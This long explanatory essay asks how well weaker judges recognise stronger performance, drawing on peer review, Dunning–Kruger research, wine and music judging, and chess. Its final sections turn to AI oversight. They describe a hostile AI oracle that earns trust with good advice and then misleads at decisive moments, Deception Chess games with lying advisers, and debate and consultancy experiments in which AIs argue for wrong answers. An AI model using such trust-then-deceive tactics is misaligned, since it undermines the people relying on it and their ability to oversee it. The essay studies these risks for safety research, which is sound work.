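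To measure novelty, the team had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then calculated what share of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. After adjusting for the proposal's topic, its length and its author's record, they estimated that the most novel proposal would score 2.7 points lower than the least novel. However, a little novelty raised the score, and the penalty fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals.

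The evaluators may have been right. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of how good the proposals really were, and they acknowledge that very novel ideas may be less likely to work. The penalty may also not extend to finished papers. *Is novel research worth doing?*, which analysed peer review at 49 journals, found no strong link between novelty and reviewers' recommendations. Perhaps reviewers are more comfortable with an unusual idea once they can see its results.

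The evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with a difference of about one point between the closest and the most distant evaluators. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so the quality of the proposals cannot explain the difference. Boudreau and colleagues think that experts notice more problems. If rivalry were the reason, the harshest scores should have gone to proposals that were both novel and very close to the evaluator's own work, but they did not.

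If so, people who know less about a subject will tend to be too generous. Averaging more of their opinions would not fix this, because they would all miss the same problems. Ranking the proposals by the scores of the closest experts instead of the whole group moved the typical proposal by about 32 places out of 150. Indirect evidence suggested that the experts were better at telling the strongest proposals apart, but the team could not confirm this without an independent measure of the proposals' quality. All the evaluators were accomplished medical researchers, so the experiment cannot show how laypeople would have done.

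### The author's name

Reviewers who are unsure how good a paper is can rely on the author's reputation. Vernon Smith, who won the Nobel memorial prize in economics in 2002, wrote a finance paper with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Smith had about 54,000 citations and Inoua had 42. They and four other economists used the paper's submission to a journal as an experiment, which Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) describe in *Nobel and novice*. The editor invited 3,299 researchers to review the paper, and 534 sent in reports. Some saw only Smith's name on the paper, some only Inoua's, and some no name.

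For the main comparison, the team used 313 reports from reviewers whose invitations had not named an author, so that the name could not affect who agreed to review:

| Name on the paper | Recommended rejection | Recommended acceptance or minor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Inoua | 65% | 10% |
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Smith | 23% | 59% |

This experiment avoids the usual objections. It does not rely on citations or on a paper chosen because it had become famous. The quality of the work cannot explain the difference, because all the reviewers read the same paper. However, the experiment used only one paper, and few authors are as eminent as Smith.

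If laureates write better papers on average, an author's name is some evidence of a paper's quality, especially for a reviewer who cannot check everything. But the reviewers who saw Smith's name also gave higher marks for things they could check themselves, such as how well the data supported the conclusions and whether the figures and tables were appropriate. Reputation had also protected Schön and Stapel.

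Closer reading may reduce the effect of prestige. At *Science*, Zhang and colleagues found that authors from the most prestigious institutions had a large advantage when editors decided which papers to send to reviewers. After review, their advantage was only about a third as large. Part of the reason may be that editors had already rejected the weaker papers. Without a measure of quality, nobody can tell how much of the original advantage was deserved.

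Journals can prevent this bias by hiding authors' names, provided reviewers cannot guess who wrote the paper, but hiding names does not make the paper easier to judge. Of the reviewers who saw no name on Smith and Inoua's paper, about half wanted to reject it, and about a quarter thought it needed minor changes at most.

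## Must one have a skill to recognise it in others?

Reviewers may fail to pick out the best papers because they do not know enough to see what is good about them. Kruger and Dunning (1999) went further in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, arguing that in many fields the knowledge needed to do a task well is the same knowledge needed to tell whether anyone has done it well. A person who does not know a rule of grammar will break it, and will also miss the mistake in somebody else's essay. If they are right, judges in those fields should become less accurate the further the work is above their own level of skill.

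The paper is famous for a different finding, that people who do worst on a test overestimate themselves the most (the Dunning–Kruger effect). A smaller experiment in the paper tested how well people judge others.

### Grading other people's tests

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell University students a 20-question grammar test. Some weeks later they invited back the top quarter, who had averaged 16.4 correct answers, and the bottom quarter, who had averaged 9.2. Each returning student received five classmates' tests, whose scores had the same average and spread as the whole class's, and estimated how many questions each classmate had got right.

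The top students' estimates correlated with the true scores at 0.66 on average, and the bottom students' at 0.37. The top students were off by about 1.8 questions per test and the bottom students by about 3.5.

The students then looked at their own tests again and estimated what percentage of their classmates they had beaten:

| | Actual percentile | Estimate before grading | Estimate after grading |
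|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 89 | 70 | 80 |
| Bottom quarter | 10 | 61 | 65 |

The top students had apparently assumed that their classmates found the test as easy as they did, and they raised their estimates once they saw otherwise. The bottom students had just read tests that were mostly better than their own, yet their estimates did not fall, and rose slightly by a statistically insignificant amount. Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, cites a similar result from medical students who watched videos of one another interviewing patients. The best students moved their self-ratings closer to their supervisors', and the weakest did not change theirs.

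The grading experiment was small, with 36 students, and the difference between the groups only just reached significance. It also does not support the strictest version of the claim, because the bottom students could to some extent tell better tests from worse ones, even though the tests they graded were on average about four questions better than their own.

Careless students might also do badly at both the test and the grading, which would link the two even if neither depended on knowledge. Another of the paper's experiments addressed this possibility with a logic puzzle. Four cards show, for example, A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The solver has to name the cards that could break the rule, which are A and 4. After 140 students had tried ten such puzzles, a random half had a short lesson in the method. All the students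 then marked each of their own answers right or wrong.

Students in the bottom quarter had solved an average of 0.3 puzzles out of ten. When they marked their own answers as right or wrong, those who had taken the lesson were correct on an average of 9.3 out of ten, compared with 3.5 for those who had not. The lesson was assigned at random, so carelessness cannot explain the gap. But it taught a method that solves every puzzle of this kind, which made it almost an answer key, and the students were marking their own work rather than other people's.

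### Underrating a perfect score

Dunning later studied how well people judge top performers. He and Jeremy Cone called the difficulty of recognising them the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whom nobody believed. In a SmartPlanet Q&A, Dunning described experiments in which people took a logical reasoning test and then estimated other students' scores on it. They could tell when a student had only four of the 20 answers right, but they thought a student with a perfect score had 12 or 13 right. Offering them up to $50 for accurate estimates did not help.

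The work seems never to have appeared as a paper. Dunning's *Vita* (2025) still listed "The Cassandra quandary" as in preparation that August, with Dunning as its only author. Dunning (2015), a review chapter in *On Identifying Human Capital*, concludes that most people fail to recognise genius in others. The figures above come from the interview, which gives no sample sizes, so they are weaker evidence than the published experiments.

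Dunning's explanation is that judges mark a correct answer wrong when they believe in a different one. A simple model shows what this would do to the marks. Suppose each of the 20 questions has five options, and a judge marks an answer right if it matches the one they would have given. The judge would get a share *a* of the questions right, the other student has *R* right, and both spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. On average the judge awards

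marks = R × a + (20 − R) × (1 − a) / 4

The first part counts correct answers that the judge also believes. The second counts questions on which both made the same mistake. If *a* is 0.65, the judge gives a student with four right answers 2.6 + 1.4 = 4 marks, which is correct, and gives one with 20 right answers 13. These are close to the figures Dunning reported.

This judge would still rank the perfect student above most others, but would not know how good that student was. The judge would also give full marks to a student who made exactly the same seven mistakes as the judge, and so would rank that student above the perfect one.

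Having several judges vote on each answer would not help when most of them make the same mistake. In a talk published as Patton and Dunning (2026), *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?*, Dunning described asking people in which American season the Earth is closest to the Sun. They were about 80% sure of their answers on average, but only 15% correctly chose winter, so a majority vote would have rejected the correct answer.

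### The statistical objection

Many critics think much of the Dunning–Kruger effect is a statistical artifact. In Kruger and Dunning's 1999 experiments, the bottom quarter scored at about the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at about the 62nd. If students had no idea how well they did and all guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter would overestimate themselves by more than 50 points on average, and the top quarter would underestimate themselves by more than 20. The graph would look much like Kruger and Dunning's, even though the worst students had no less insight than the best.

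Luck in the test adds to the pattern. Some people in the bottom quarter had a bad day, so their higher opinion of themselves is partly right. This is regression to the mean, in which people selected for an extreme score on one measure tend to be less extreme on another. The blog Economics from the Top Down (2022) attributes the pattern to autocorrelation, meaning that the test score appears on both sides of the comparison. An overestimate is the self-rating minus the score, so low scores tend to go with large overestimates. A critic in Scientific American says that comparing percentiles instead of scores greatly exaggerates the bottom quarter's error.

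In his 2011 chapter, Dunning replied that calling the effect regression renames it without explaining why people's self-ratings follow their performance so loosely. He and his colleagues had also corrected for luck in the test scores, which hardly reduced the overestimates. The weakest students also overestimated how many questions they had answered correctly, so the error was not limited to percentile ratings.

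The correction accounts for luck, but it doesn't address the suggestion that everyone has equally little insight. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) provide better evidence on that. They repeated the grammar and logic experiments with thousands of people, compared statistical models of the results, and found that low scorers were worse at telling whether their answers were right.

Tournament chess players should know their own strength, because they have public ratings based on their results. In *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* (2025), Heck, Benjamin and colleagues surveyed 3,388 of them, who had played in tournaments for almost 19 years on average. On average, the players thought their true ability was 89 Elo points above their rating. By the Elo formula, a player who is 89 points stronger than an opponent can expect to score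 about 63 points in a hundred games, compared with 50 for an equal player. Some might have been improving faster than their ratings showed, but a year later only 11.3% of the overconfident players had reached the rating they claimed.

UCLA Anderson Review's *Unflattering Facts Don't Dent Positive Self-Assessments* called this perhaps the strongest evidence yet for both overconfidence and the Dunning–Kruger effect. The evidence for overconfidence is strong, because random errors in the ratings would largely cancel out across so many players. The low-rated players overestimated themselves most, as Kruger and Dunning would predict, but regression to the mean could explain part of that difference.

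The statistical objection hardly affects the experiment on grading other people's tests. That experiment compared how closely each group's estimates followed their classmates' true scores, rather than comparing people's own scores with their self-ratings. Luck in the original test would have put some students in the wrong group, but this would make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

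The objection is stronger against the Cassandra result. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, and an unsure judge may guess near the middle. But such a judge would also overestimate the poor tests, and Dunning says people judged those correctly.

### Musicians and wine

Kruger and Dunning thought their claim had exceptions. Basketball coaches can understand the game without being able to dunk, and appraisers can value fine calligraphy without being able to produce it. Performing in such fields takes physical skill as well as knowledge, but judging takes only the knowledge. Judging a free throw takes even less knowledge, because anyone can see whether the ball went in.

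A competition juror may likewise hear what makes a pianist outstanding without being able to play at that level. Nobody has an independent measure of which finalist is best, but researchers can check whether the jurors' rankings depend on things that should not matter.

In *Expert Opinion and Compensation* (2003), Victor Ginsburgh and Jan van Ours studied rankings in the Queen Elisabeth piano competition in Brussels. Its jurors are eminent musicians, and its twelve finalists play over six evenings in random order. Those who played early tended to rank lower, though the order should not have mattered. The finalists play a concerto written for the competition, so the jurors may need several hearings to learn what to listen for. Early finalists may also actually sound worse if the orchestra is still getting used to the piece.

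Order also matters in other competitions. *Save the Last Dance for Me* (Wändi Bruine de Bruin, 2005) found that later performers got better marks in figure skating and the Eurovision Song Contest.

Ginsburgh and van Ours also found that a higher rank led to a more successful career, even when the pianist owed that rank to the playing order. A jury therefore cannot cite its winners' later success as proof that it chose well, because winning helped cause that success.

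In *Sight over Sound in the Judgment of Music Performance* (2013), Chia-Jung Tsay asked people to pick the winners of international competitions from short clips of the top three finalists. Guessing would succeed a third of the time. People generally said that sound mattered most, but those who heard only the sound did no better than guessing, while those who watched silent video picked the winner about half the time. Professional musicians showed the same pattern.

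The original juries may have been swayed by what they saw, or the best players may move differently. Tsay counted a choice as correct if it matched the jury's, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A clip of a few seconds also leaves out most of what a juror hears.

Later replications narrowed the finding. Mehr, Scannell and Winner (2018) obtained the same result with Tsay's clips but not reliably with others. Chiba, Ozaki and colleagues (2023) tested classical piano and the Tsugaru shamisen, a Japanese lute, and found that the relative value of sight and sound depended on how much the performers differed in quality. Tsay's result is therefore most informative about choosing between nearly equal performers.

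Wine judges are simpler to test, because an experimenter can serve them the same wine more than once. For *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Robert Hodgson hid three samples from one bottle among the 30 wines in a tasting. He tested 65 to 70 judges a year for four years. Only about 10% consistently scored all three samples in the same medal group. Another 10% sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. The judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than wines they liked.

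In a follow-up the next year, Hodgson compared 13 American competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those won nothing at another competition. Differences in taste may explain some of the disagreement between competitions, but not why a judge gives different scores to the same bottle at one sitting. Gawel and Godden (2008) tested 571 experienced tasters in Australia and found that some were far more consistent than others, and that combining several tasters' scores made the results more consistent.

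### What judges use instead

People who cannot assess quality directly rely on cues that seem to go with it. Dunning cites an experiment in which people rated a wine as more pleasant when they were told that it cost $90 instead of $10. Peer reviewers judged a paper more favourably when it had a Nobel laureate's name on it. Such cues can be reasonable guides, but a producer who knows which ones a judge relies on can supply them without the quality, for example by raising the price of a wine, which is much easier than improving it.

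Consistency is another misleading cue. When Dunning and a colleague re-examined the card puzzles, they found that 28 students had used one method throughout and solved all ten, while eight had used one wrong method throughout and solved none. On average, the first group thought they had 8.9 right and the second 8.3. These students were judging themselves, but a systematic mistake could presumably also impress a judge who does not know the right method.

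People with no opinion on a claim tend to accept it. In the talk with Patton, Dunning described showing one group a set of science headlines and another group the same headlines with the meaning reversed. Since only one version of each could be true, unbiased readers would have accepted half on average, but the participants accepted well over half. Those who knew more science were somewhat better at recognising true headlines, but their main advantage was in rejecting false ones.

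## How well do weaker chess players judge stronger play?

Anyone with a chess engine can check whether a player chose a good move, whereas nobody can check whether a competition jury chose the best pianist. Elo ratings show the skill gap between a player and a judge, and every game has a clear result. Regan and Biswas, in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play*, add that tournament games are public and the players are competing in earnest.

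Chess engines evaluate positions in pawns. An evaluation of +2 means White's advantage is worth about two extra pawns, and −2 means the same for Black. These are estimates, because an engine searches a limited number of moves ahead, and a deeper search sometimes changes them. But they are accurate enough to serve as a near-perfect ground truth for testing human judges.

### Rating players by their moves

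Elo ratings depend on results, and a player can win a bad game because the opponent played even worse. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, showed how to rate players by the moves themselves. They collected tournament games between players with nearly identical ratings and had an engine, Rybka 3, evaluate the legal moves in each position. They left out the first eight moves of every game, which players often know by heart, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. A player's error is the value of the engine's best move minus the value of the move played. For games from 2006 to 2009, they found:

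| Elo rating | Moves matching the engine's choice | Average error per move, in pawns |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, chose the engine's move only 13 percentage points more often than players rated 1600, who are ordinary club players. In a game with 30 evaluated moves, a 2700 player should match the engine about 17 times, a 2400 player 15 or 16 times and a 1600 player about 13 times. Chance typically shifts such a count by nearly three, so one game reveals very little about whether a player is rated 2400 or 2700. Over 1,000 moves, the expected count is 518 for the 2400 player and 563 for the 2700 player, and chance typically shifts each by only about 16.

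The full method also takes into account how much worse the other moves were. A move that is δ pawns worse than the best one gets the weight

weight = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The best move has a weight of 1, and the chance that a player chooses any move is its weight divided by the total weight of all the moves. Regan and Haworth fit *s* and *c* to the moves players actually made. A small *s* means the player notices small differences between moves, and a large *c* means the player reliably avoids the clearly worse ones. Suppose there are only two legal moves, and one is 0.2 pawns worse than the other. With the values fitted to players rated 2700, the worse move has a weight of 0.20, so they would choose it 0.20/1.20 of the time, or about 17%. Players rated 1600 would choose it about 25% of the time.

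Regan and Biswas convert the fitted values back into a rating. They calculate the average error that a player with those values would make on a fixed set of positions, so that nobody loses points for having had difficult games, and then use the formula

rating = 3475 − 13,896 × average error

Vladimir Kramnik's 274 rated moves in the 2008 world championship match gave him an estimated rating of 2534, with a margin of error from 2246 to 2821. The 21,397 rated moves in all the world championship matches from 1972 to 2012 gave an estimate of 2728, with a margin from 2699 to 2756. The players' average official rating was 2730. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of moves, so a single game with 30 rated moves would leave an uncertainty of roughly 750 points either way.

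Soergel, Chnaras and Song's *Guess the Elo* found the same pattern in about 30,000 games checked with Stockfish, a modern engine. The quality of a player's moves in one game was only weakly related to their rating, but the average over ten games was a much better guide to it.

### What one move reveals

An engine is a far stronger judge than the players it rates, but a weaker player deciding which of two experts to trust may have no engine and see only a few of the experts' moves.

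In a forum discussion of chess advice, one participant estimated how much a single recommended move could reveal about an adviser's skill. Ratings run from about 800 to 3500, and a gap of 300 points is enough to tell two players apart reasonably well in one game. If a game consists of 30 separate tests of skill, one for each move, the effect of skill is 30 times as large over the game as on one move, while the effect of luck is only about 5.5 times as large (the square root of 30). One move is therefore about 5.5 times less informative than a game. Two advisers would have to be about 1,650 points apart for one move to separate them as well as a game separates players 300 points apart, and few pairs of strong advisers differ by nearly that much.

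The participant also considered the possibility that most moves hardly matter and a few decide the game. Two strong advisers would then usually recommend equally good moves, so a judge could not tell the advisers apart. At a rare decisive moment, though, a judge might learn nearly as much about them from one recommendation as from a whole game.

Engine games support this second view. Keren (2026), in *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess*, had two equally strong engines play each other and let a much stronger engine choose some of White's moves. Without help, White scored an average of 0.51 points per game. Replacing one move at random raised this only to 0.512, and replacing five raised it to 0.585. But when the program waited until the stronger engine's move was expected to bring a large gain, one replacement raised the score to 0.656, and four raised it to about 0.91. People would probably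 gain less, because they waste good positions more often than engines do.

Which strong adviser a judge follows usually matters little, but at a few moments it matters a great deal. A dishonest adviser could presumably exploit this by giving sound advice for most of the game and recommending one bad move at a decisive moment.

### Spotting engine help

Spotting cheaters is another test of whether players can recognise superhuman moves. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, ran two experiments on this, which Pedro Pinhata describes in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*.

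One was a tournament in which eight players, rated from 1600 to 2300, each played every other player twice. Before each round, Smerdon told some players that they would receive an engine's suggestions at critical moments. After the tournament, players could spend points accusing opponents of cheating. A correct accusation earned an extra point, a wrong one lost the point spent, and a cheat who was caught lost more.

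Players' accusations were right 69% of the time, which Smerdon calls "not a whole lot better" than the 50% expected from guessing. This figure leaves out the cheats whom nobody accused, so it doesn't show what share of cheats the players caught. Players could also accuse only the opponents they suspected most, which should have made the figure higher than if they had judged every game.

The best predictor of an accusation of cheating was how many blunders the accuser had made. Neither the number of engine moves the opponent had played nor the rating gap between the players made a difference. So the accusers seem to have been judging partly by how badly their own game had gone. Smerdon suspects they were unconsciously shifting the blame for their own bad play. The cheats gained less than they might have because they felt distracted and guilty, and played worse than usual when they had to choose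 their own moves.

In Smerdon's other experiment, more than 4,000 people with verified ratings looked at seven complete games and decided whether one of the players in each was cheating. They could see an engine's evaluation after every move and analyse the games with other engines. On average they were right about 54% of the time, or in 3.8 games out of seven, when guessing would give 3.5. Stronger players did better, but years of experience mattered more, and even people who had played for over ten years were right only 58% of the time. Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players, got three out of seven right. Smerdon thinks that some very strong players greatly overestimate how well they can spot cheats, much as tournament players overestimate their own strength.

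The test-takers could already see an engine's evaluation of each move, so these results do not show that players cannot tell good moves from bad ones. They had to work out whether a player or an engine had found the moves, and a strong player on a good day can find many of the same moves as an engine. The games may not have contained enough evidence to tell the two apart. A cheat who takes only a few moves from an engine plays the rest of the game unaided, and one game is too short to measure anyone's strength accurately. Smerdon also points out that his test-takers could not follow the same player from game to game.

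### Taking a stronger player's advice

A more direct test is to give players advice of varying quality and see whether they take the right advice. *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap* (Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul, 2025) reports such a test with 102 tournament players in Lebanon. About half had official ratings, which averaged 1490.

The players evaluated 20 positions from past games in two rounds of ten. For each position they chose one of four answers: a slight or a large advantage, for White or for Black. They then saw another person's answers to the same ten positions and could change their own. In one round the adviser was an International Master rated 2335, who had got 75% right. In the other it was an unrated casual player who had got 15% right, which is worse than guessing. Some players knew which adviser they had, while the rest knew only that the two were equally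 likely. One randomly chosen answer earned $10 if it was correct.

Even players who knew that the advice came from the master often ignored it. When they disagreed with the master, those in the lower-rated half kept their own answer 47% of the time, and those in the higher-rated half 53%. Among all players, including those who did not know who the adviser was, both halves improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points after seeing the master's answers. The lower-rated half went from 33% correct to 43%, and the higher-rated half from 41% to 51%. A player who copied all the master's answers would have got 75%.

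When the players did not know who the adviser was, they kept their own answers more often, 64% of the time in the lower-rated half and 80% in the higher-rated half. Bouacida and colleagues found no evidence that these players could tell good advice from bad. Players who knew who the adviser was mostly ignored the casual player, but they could do that from the description alone.

Weaker players have trouble recognising a master by how often they agree with one. Two people who are both right will give the same answer, but a player who is usually wrong will disagree with a master almost as often as with a casual player. Among those who knew the adviser, the higher-rated half initially disagreed with the master on 58% of positions and with the casual player on 73%. For the lower-rated half, the figures were 67% and 72%, a difference of about half an answer over ten positions.

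The advisers gave answers without reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether explanations would have helped. The players also had only four minutes to reconsider ten positions.

Following good advice can hurt a chess player who then has to continue alone. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a study in which chess players did worse after following accurate recommendations from an AI. The magazine calls this the "uncharted waters" effect. An engine rates a move on the assumption that the best moves will follow, so a player who cannot find them may end up in a position too difficult to handle.

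Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, tested moves chosen to suit a player's level as an alternative to those chosen by the chess engine Stockfish. They trained a model on millions of positions from online games to predict how people of a given rating would play and how their games would end, then used it to recommend the move that would work best for those people. Twenty players continued 600 games after Stockfish, the new method or a model imitating human play had chosen one move for them. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with the moves suited to their level than with Stockfish's. Stronger players did equally well with both.

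The benefit would be much smaller in ordinary play, because the team had selected positions where it expected a large benefit. In simulations from random positions, the new method beat Stockfish's moves by about two percentage points for players rated 800 and 0.3 points for those rated 2400. Still, a weak player who rejects the engine's best move may sometimes be choosing sensibly, even if the engine rates the choice as an error.

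### An adviser who may be lying

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess to study advice from an AI that might be hostile. In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by exchanging messages with people. A player would receive advice from one of two chess oracles, both far stronger than the player, with one trained to help the player win and the other to make the player lose. The player would know how likely each oracle is but not which one is giving the advice, and the odds would be bad enough that ignoring all the advice would be better than following all of it. Developers would train the oracles on AI players before trying them on people.

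The hostile oracle has to recommend moves that look good but lose several moves later. If it recommends an obvious blunder, the player will stop listening. If it recommends strong moves to gain trust, the player may get such a good position that they can win without further help.

Honest advice is also difficult, because the best move may look strange to a weaker player and the hostile oracle could write anything the honest one might write in its defence. The honest oracle may therefore have to recommend strong moves that also look strong to the player. This wastes some of its greater skill, because it cannot use the moves the player would find least convincing.

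Miller and colleagues use a game with doors to show when an adviser can prove its honesty. A player may open two of many doors. One door hides a large prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. An oracle that knows what is behind every door recommends one before each choice. An honest oracle can start by recommending the door with the large prize. After finding the prize, the player can safely trust the next recommendation, because a hostile oracle would never have given away the large prize to gain control over a choice that matters less.

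Now suppose there is a trap behind one of the empty doors. It goes off only if the player opens that door second, and it does far more harm than the large prize does good. A hostile oracle would give away the large prize to get the player to open the trapped door next. The honest oracle's best opening recommendation therefore no longer proves its honesty, because a hostile oracle would make the same one. Good advice in the past is weak evidence of honesty if the stakes are about to rise.

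### Deception Chess

In 2023, members of an online forum tried a version of this with people, which they called Deception Chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the player lose. The advisers could explain their suggestions and argue with one another, but could not use engines. Each game had a three-hour limit.

Alex was the weak player in the first game. The organiser, who was also the honest adviser, very roughly estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the advisers' at 1500 to 1600, and the computer's at 1200 to 1300. Under the Elo formula, Alex's expected score against the computer without help was about 0.09, and an adviser's was about 0.85.

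Alex won. One deceiver believed he had already lost Alex's trust when he began recommending a king move that everyone else thought was bad. He felt unable to back down, because an honest adviser would not have given in to people who were probably lying. But Alex thought there was a 70% chance that the other deceiver was the honest one of the remaining two advisers.

Alex won partly because the deceivers spent the first half of the game giving good advice to gain his trust, as Miller and colleagues had warned a hostile oracle might. They got him to make one serious mistake, on move 17, and the honest adviser did not see what was wrong with it. Four moves later, the honest adviser recommended a queen move that would have been bad for Alex. The more trusted deceiver argued against it, suggesting it was a plot, and Alex played a different queen move, which turned out to be the best available.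 Near the end, the honest adviser found a simple way to win, but it involved giving up a pawn and everybody was suspicious of it. Alex won another way after the computer made several mistakes.

The result is weak evidence that people can work out the truth, because Alex had not worked out who was honest. The organiser, however, took it as a hopeful sign.

The skill gap was wider in the second game. Max was new to chess, and his advisers were rated about 1900 on Chess.com. The computer was officially rated 1400, though the organiser thought this was too high. The advisers could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with Max, so they had to argue from general principles. This made it harder for the honest adviser to show that his suggestions were better, because the deceivers could appeal to principles just as easily.

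Max, playing Black, lost the game with his 22nd move, when his knight captured a rook on the corner square a1 (22...Nxa1). Before the capture, the two queens were side by side, and each could take the other. White had not been able to take Max's queen on the previous turn because Max's knight had given check and White had to move the king. Now it was Max's turn, and one of the deceivers told him to take the rook with his knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and Max took the rook at once.

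This capture did not give check, so White could take Max's queen. Players usually value a queen at nine pawns and a rook at five, and Max's knight was now also stuck in the corner. He only needed to make his captures in the other order. If his queen had taken White's queen first, White would have had to recapture on the next move, and Max's knight could then have taken the rook. White gave checkmate on move 34.

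Afterwards, Max was sure that the adviser who had recommended the capture was lying. He had not realised there were two deceivers, but once he learned this, he picked out the other with 90% confidence. He may have been less certain before he saw the result of the advice. Max still lost, while Alex won despite trusting one of the deceivers.

Spotting the blunder also took very little skill. Max only had to look one move ahead and ask what White could capture. His loss therefore shows more about how little a hurried beginner can check than about how well experts can hide a trap.

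### Was it a fair test?

The most obvious objection is that there were only two games, and the organiser never managed to arrange more. In the second, Max was also unfamiliar with chess notation, and on move 15 he mistakenly moved a different pawn from the one his advisers recommended. A critic argued that a beginner who kept making such mistakes would lose even if all the advisers were honest. The organiser thought a longer time limit would have made the game more realistic.

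Somebody replied that confusion and lack of time are part of the problem the game is meant to represent. People who ask an AI for help with alignment research will also misunderstand things and make simple errors, and a good adviser has to anticipate this. Honest advisers could have stopped the game for a few minutes to teach Max the notation. If they feared he would not trust them, that would be worth knowing too.

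Confusion belongs in the test, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much confusion and deception each contributed to Max's losses. The organiser could have had Max play the same opponent with three honest advisers. If he had still lost most of his games, deception would not have been the main cause.

In November 2023, a reader who guessed his chess rating at about 1450 took up a related challenge with more time. The forum post *AI debate* presented a position with two imaginary AI advisers, one honest and one deceptive, both played by the post's writer. The reader questioned both at length but never asked the honest adviser about the weak point in the deceptive adviser's argument. He chose the deceptive adviser with 75% confidence. That adviser's move put him about two pawns behind, while the honest adviser's would have put him about two pawns ahead. When he checked the position with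 an engine, he still could not see why he was losing, even after six more moves by each side.

In another position from the same post, readers saw only a written debate. The same reader at first favoured the better move, but the honest adviser defended it with a sequence of moves too long for him to check, so he became suspicious and switched sides. Two stronger readers, one rated 2100 by the US Chess Federation and one rated 1900 on Chess.com, also chose the worse move. The two moves were close in strength, which made the test hard and the mistake small. The example still illustrates Miller and colleagues' point that being right is not enough if the player cannot follow the reasons. The same difficulty arises in debates between AI models.

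The closest later and larger version had only AI players. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* that one hidden deceiver could turn a team's usual advantage into a losing position.

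## What happens when weaker judges assess stronger AI models?

A chess player with a much stronger adviser is roughly like a person who relies on an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers have studied this situation directly in work on scalable oversight, the search for methods that let weaker judges supervise stronger AI systems. In a typical experiment, an AI tries to persuade a judge that its answer to a question is right, and the experimenter compares the judge's verdict with an answer key.

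### Creating a skill gap

The experimenter needs a judge who is less able than the AI to find the answer. The simplest method is to have a smaller or older model judge a larger one. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the adviser and three weaker models as judges. Another method is to let only the adviser read an article, while the judge sees the question and whatever passages the adviser quotes. This creates a gap in information, and one genuine quotation may be enough to settle the question. A gap in ability is harder to close, since quotations won't make a judge better at mathematics, for example.

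The judge usually chooses between two answers. In consultancy, a single AI argues for one of them. The judge can question it and knows that it may be arguing for the wrong answer. In debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about technologies that few of them knew well. One question was whether American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s restricted an existing market (the correct answer) or was limited to exploratory research. In a round of consultancy, an AI arguing for the wrong answer might make the true but misleading point that Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, before one had flown. The judge could reply with a question, but would have to think to ask about other countries' aircraft.

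In a debate, the judge would read the same argument next to one from a second AI. The second AI might point out that the Anglo-French Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and that American rules kept it from flying faster than sound over land. In the next round, each AI could respond to the other. The judge would no longer have to think of the right question, because the second AI can raise it.

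*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. Anyone who asks a chatbot for advice is therefore using a weaker method than debate, if debate works as intended.

### One adviser or two

Kenton and colleagues compared the methods on nine sets of questions, covering subjects such as mathematics, science and reading comprehension. For each question, the consultant argued once for the right answer and once for the wrong one. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every type of task. But consultancy was easy to beat, because a judge who believed every consultant would score only 50%.

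An AI in ordinary use argues for the answer it has chosen. To imitate this, Kenton and colleagues separately analysed the cases where the consultant argued for the answer it gave when asked directly. On text questions with nothing hidden from the judge, that answer was right 84% of the time, so a judge who always agreed would be 84% accurate without catching any mistakes. The weak judges came close to always agreeing, since they believed the consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right.

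In debate, where a second AI argued against the first one's choice, judges caught the first AI's wrong answers much more often but also rejected its right answers slightly more often. The Lebanese chess players made the opposite mistake from the judges in consultancy, rejecting a master's answer about half the time when it differed from their own.

Kenton and colleagues also compared debate with giving the judge no help. When the AIs had an article that the judge could not see, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though judges did better still if they read the article themselves. When the judge could see everything the AIs could, the benefit was small or absent. GPT-3.5 improved, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not improve significantly, and Gemma 7B did better without debate. Debaters may therefore be better at finding relevant passages for a judge than at helping one follow difficult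 reasoning.

### What happens as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured the gap between models in Elo points. They took each model's general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote on which of two models gave the better reply. At a gap of 400 points, users would prefer the stronger model's reply about 91% of the time.

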